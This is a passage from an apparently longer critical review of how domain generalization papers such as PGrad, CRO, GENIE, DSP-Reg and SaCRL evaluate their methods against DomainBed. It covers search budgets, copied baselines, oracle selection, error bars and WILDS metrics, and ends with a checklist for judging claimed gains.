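| Wang and colleagues | 2 | 3 | the whole search | training domains | ResNet-50 | copied |
| Cho and colleagues | "20 train-validation splits" | 3 | unclear | training domains | ResNet-50 | copied in the main tables |
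| Han and colleagues | not stated | 3 | not stated | training domains | ResNet-50 | apparently copied |
| Jalaldoust and Bareinboim | 20 | 3 | the search, after one ERM run | training domains | ResNet-50, AugMix weights | copied |
| Behnam and Wang | 4 penalty weights | 5 | apparently only the training | the test domain | frozen ResNet-18 | re-run |

Only Jalaldoust and Bareinboim clearly match DomainBed's search budget. Cho and colleagues list search ranges for four hyperparameters, so their 20 "splits" are probably 20 hyperparameter settings, but their wording is ambiguous.

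### Narrow search ranges

Arpit and colleagues cut the number of runs to save computing time, then shrank the search space so that six runs could cover it. Wang and colleagues did much the same, with two settings and three repeats. They kept DomainBed's default learning rate and, except on DomainNet, its default batch size. They drew weight decay from 0.000001 to 0.0001 rather than up to 0.01. Narrowing the search was sensible, because two draws from the full ranges would usually miss the best settings.

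Narrowing a hyperparameter search range requires knowing beforehand where the good values are. PGrad has a second learning rate, which Wang and colleagues fixed at 0.1 because it worked well on every dataset. They do not say whether they judged this on validation or test data. If a baseline has to search a wide range while the new method starts from values already known to work, part of the gain comes from that earlier knowledge.

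For PGrad we can estimate how much this matters, because Arpit and colleagues trained ERM with the same narrow ranges.

| Dataset | PGrad | Gain over DomainBed's ERM | Gain over ERM with narrow ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLCS | 79.3 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| PACS | 85.1 | −0.4 | 0.7 |
| Office-Home | 69.3 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| Terra Incognita | 49.0 | 2.9 | 0.7 |
| Average | 70.7 | 1.8 | 1.6 |

The average gain barely changes, so the narrow ranges probably did not cause it. But the gain on Terra Incognita, the largest of the four, mostly disappears. Since the two groups ran their experiments separately, differences of a few tenths mean little.

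Some papers leave settings out of their hyperparameter search. PGrad keeps only the top few directions of the training path, and a variant called PGrad-B also splits each batch into smaller ones. The search ranges include neither the number of directions nor the number of splits. Wang and colleagues tried four values for the number of directions in PGrad-B on PACS and got test accuracies of 86.1%, 86.4%, 87.0% and 86.5%. They report the 87.0% in their main table. If they used these scores to choose the number of directions, it was a small case of oracle selection. That can explain at most 0.9 points of PGrad-B's 1.5-point lead over ERM on PACS, and probably much less.

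Search ranges can also determine which networks are available for selection. On Colored MNIST with the reversed domain held out, Jalaldoust and Bareinboim report 76.0% accuracy for CRO and about 10% for all fourteen baselines, using training-domain validation for every method. That rule favours networks that use colour, so CRO can only have reached 76% if none of its candidate networks relied on colour in the usual way. Most DomainBed methods can reduce to ERM at some setting, but CRO's search apparently included no such setting.

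This is a legitimate way to beat the rule, since a method's designers may choose its search space. But I would not read the 76.0% as proof that CRO learned the digits' shapes. A network that used only shape would be at most 75% accurate on average, and equally accurate in every domain. The paper's plot of errors shows many CRO checkpoints with an error of 35% to 42% on the training domains and only 22% to 30% on the test domain. These networks must be using colour in the opposite direction to its correlation with the label in training, which helps only because the test domain reverses that correlation.

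### Copied baselines

Copying scores from DomainBed's tables is reasonable if the new method runs under the same conditions. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim gave CRO the same search budget as the baselines, but started from a ResNet-50 pretrained with AugMix, while the baselines started from the usual ImageNet weights. Teterwak and colleagues found that AugMix weights alone raised the DomainBed average by 1.8 points. CRO trails ERM by 0.9 points on PACS. It ranks first on Office-Home, 0.6 points ahead of CORAL (69.3% against 68.7%), and the better weights could account for that lead.

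CRO's first stage is ordinary ERM training from the AugMix weights, and its second stage refines the result. Reporting the accuracy of the first-stage networks would have provided a fair baseline with almost no extra work and shown how much the second stage adds, but the results tables do not include these figures.

GENIE's paper contains two scores for what should be the same baseline on Office-Home, ERM trained with SGD (plain stochastic gradient descent). In their main comparison, Cho and colleagues copy a score of 68.5%. In a second table, on training time, they run SGD themselves for the same number of steps and get 51.3%. GENIE beats the copied score by 1.2 points and the new one by 18.7. SGD improved to 63.9% with three times as many steps, so its learning rate was probably too low in the second experiment. For Adam, the optimiser that DomainBed uses, the two tables agree on PACS (84.2%)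 but differ by 4.0 points on Office-Home.

Another comparison, between the optimisers GENIE and Adam, includes baselines that failed to train. When each model learned from a single domain, RSC with Adam scored 2.1% on Office-Home, where guessing among the 65 classes would score about 1.5%. RSC with GENIE scored 54.4%. GENIE's lead over Adam across four datasets is 20.6 points, but it falls to 10.0 without Office-Home. A hyperparameter search using validation accuracy should have rejected a network that performed near chance, so the failure is better evidence of poor tuning than of a weakness in Adam.

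Han and colleagues say they strictly follow DomainBed's protocol. The average ERM scores in their main table equal DomainBed's on all five datasets, but the error bars differ. On Terra Incognita, ERM's error bar is ± 1.8 in DomainBed and ± 0.3 in their table. DSP-Reg scores 50.7 ± 0.2 on that dataset, against 46.1 for ERM. If the error bars are standard errors, $t$ for this gain is about 13 with their ERM error bar and about 2.5 with DomainBed's, and the second value gives a p-value of about 0.06.

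Their control experiment has a similar problem. With the penalty weight at zero, DSP-Reg becomes ERM, and Han and colleagues report 97.2%, 84.7%, 80.8% and 79.3% on the four PACS domains. These scores exactly match DomainBed's published ERM results. A fresh run would be very unlikely to reproduce all four, so the control probably comes from DomainBed's table. If so, the 2.0-point gain includes differences between the two laboratories' setups as well as the effect of the penalty.

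Copied scores can also come from different versions of a table. Arpit and colleagues list MMD's average over five datasets as 63.6%, while Wang and colleagues list 58.8%, and both appear to be DomainBed results. On DomainNet the two scores are 39.4% and 23.4%, and the lower one probably includes the failed repeat described earlier. The numbers most likely changed between versions of the DomainBed paper. A new method's margin over MMD can therefore differ by almost five points depending on which version was copied.

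Finally, copied baseline scores become outdated. The main tables for GENIE (2025) and DSP-Reg (2026) still use ERM scores from 2020. The two methods average 66.9% and 66.7% across five datasets, but neither table includes ERM++, which reached 67.6% in 2023 with a ResNet-50 and the usual weights. ERM++ trains for longer and uses extra data, so the comparison would be unequal, but it is the one a practitioner would want.

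### Seeds, frozen networks and tuning on the test domain

Han and colleagues report a single penalty weight, 0.001, for DSP-Reg, although they say they tuned it separately for each test domain. They do not say whether their three seeds repeat the hyperparameter search or only the final training. If the seeds repeat only the final training, the error bars leave out variation from the search.

The GENIE experiments with a single training domain happen to contain a measure of that luck. CORAL has nothing to align when there is only one domain, so "CORAL with GENIE" is the same method as GENIE alone, but the paper lists different scores for them:

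| | PACS | VLCS | Office-Home | Terra Incognita |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GENIE | 69.5 | 69.9 | 58.6 | 36.0 |
| CORAL with GENIE | 70.9 | 69.2 | 56.4 | 36.7 |
| Difference | 1.4 | −0.7 | −2.2 | 0.7 |

The differences are as large as many published gains. The usual setup may have less noise, because training on one domain is probably noisier than training on three.

Behnam and Wang depart furthest from DomainBed and disclose most of their changes. They freeze a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet and train only a small network on its features, arguing that any difference between methods must then come from the training objective. They re-ran every baseline. SaCRL averaged 64.3% on PACS, compared with 62.2% for ERM. The scores were 78.7% and 74.3% on VLCS, and 59.6% and 56.5% on Office-Home.

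These results compare the objectives under equal conditions, but few people need to keep the network frozen. In DomainBed, fine-tuning the same ResNet-18 with ERM gave 79.1% on PACS, almost 15 points more than SaCRL. The claim of state-of-the-art accuracy on PACS therefore holds only among methods that leave the network frozen. When Behnam and Wang fine-tuned the whole network and tested on photographs, SaCRL scored 95.0%, ERM 95.1% and IRM 95.2%. This is weak evidence in either direction, and sketches would have been a better test, because photographs are the easiest PACS domain for a network pretrained on ImageNet.

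The SaCRL paper chooses the method's penalty weight from four values by accuracy on the test domain, and follows Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's recommendation to label this as oracle selection. ERM has no penalty weight to choose in this way. Even if all four weights were equally good, picking the best on test data would raise SaCRL's score by about one standard deviation of the noise, on average. The DomainBed results table has no error bars, so it is hard to say how many points that is.

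### PGrad on WILDS

Wang and colleagues also tested PGrad on two WILDS datasets, using the default networks and three seeds. On FMoW they report 52.1% for PGrad-B, 51.8% for Fish, 50.9% for IRM and 50.5% for CORAL, and describe their results as state of the art.

The table leaves out ERM, whose published score on the same measure is 53.0%, and does not use the official metric. The paper describes the FMoW score as an average over regions in one place and as the worst region's accuracy in another. The numbers match overall accuracy, since Fish scores 51.8% overall and 34.6% in its worst region. For PovertyMap, the paper reports correlations of 0.80 and 0.82, averaged over urban and rural areas. The main WILDS metric instead takes the lower of the urban and rural correlations, and ERM scores 0.45 on it. The paper also uses three seeds instead of the five official folds.

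PGrad might do well in the worst region, as Fish does, so this doesn't show that it fails on WILDS. But the table omits ordinary training's higher overall score on FMoW.

### What the full protocol costs and what cheaper designs keep

Most of these shortcuts are explained by the computing time the full protocol takes. On the five DomainBed datasets that use a ResNet, evaluating one method means training 1,320 networks, or 132 with the budget that Wang and colleagues used. Han and colleagues measured about 2.8 training steps per second for DSP-Reg. At that speed, training 1,320 networks would keep their four A100 graphics processors busy for about a week, not counting evaluation. Their main table has 19 baselines, so re-running all of them would take more than four months.

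Re-running everything is therefore unrealistic for most groups, but re-running ERM would only double the week. Several cheaper designs also keep much of what the protocol is for:

- **Use fewer datasets.** Jalaldoust and Bareinboim kept 20 settings and three repeats but left out DomainNet. PACS took about 17 hours on two H100 processors, and Office-Home 10 to 12. This keeps the search intact and gives up breadth.
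- **Reuse part of the training.** They also trained CRO's first stage only once per test domain and repeat, or 12 times per dataset, and started all 20 settings from it. The search still covers the hyperparameters that CRO adds, but not the learning rate of the first stage.
- **Narrow the ranges for every method.** Six runs per test domain can be enough if ERM and its rivals get the same ranges and the same number of draws. The ranges should come from earlier work on other datasets, or from validation scores.
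- **Search once, then add seeds.** The multimodal benchmark described earlier does this with 13 runs instead of 60. The comparison stays equal, but the error bars no longer include the search.

### Benchmarks for time series and graphs

Researchers in other fields have adopted the rules almost unchanged. WOODS applies DomainBed's design, with the same 60 runs per method and test domain, to time series such as recordings of brain activity and movement. Its code runs the same hyperparameter search for the baselines as for a researcher's own method.

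GOOD, the graph benchmark described earlier, runs each hyperparameter setting three times and the selected setting ten times. Averaging three runs cuts the noise in each validation score by a factor of about 1.7, so a setting is less likely to be selected because of one lucky run. The ten final runs give a precise estimate of the selected setting's performance but, unlike DomainBed's repeated searches, do not show whether another search would have selected a different one.

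With 20 hyperparameter settings, GOOD's design would take 70 runs per method and DomainBed's would take 60 for one test domain, so neither clearly needs less compute. GOOD's design is suited to evaluating a particular tuned model, while DomainBed's is suited to evaluating a method that others will have to tune again.

### A checklist for reading a claimed gain

1. **Who ran the baseline?** Look for an ERM run in the authors' own code. If the ERM scores are 85.5 on PACS and 66.5 on Office-Home, they almost certainly come from DomainBed's table.
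2. **Are the pretrained weights the same?** A better set of ImageNet weights can add more than the method does.
3. **How many settings did each method get, and from what ranges?** Check for constants that the authors fixed outside the search.
4. **What data chose them?** This includes the checkpoint, the penalty weight and any constant in a sensitivity plot that shows test accuracy.
5. **What did each repeat redo?** If only the seed changed, the error bars are too small for a claim about the method.
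6. **Is the gain in points or per cent?** Cho and colleagues report that GENIE beats Adam by 5.69%, which is 3.6 points (66.9 against 63.3).
7. **Does one dataset supply most of it?** Check whether a baseline there scores close to guessing.
8. **What happens with the new part switched off?** A run with a penalty weight of zero, on the same network and in the same code, is the most useful single number a paper can give.
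9. **Is a strong, simple baseline missing?** On DomainBed that means ERM++ or weight averaging. On WILDS it means ERM itself, on the official metric.
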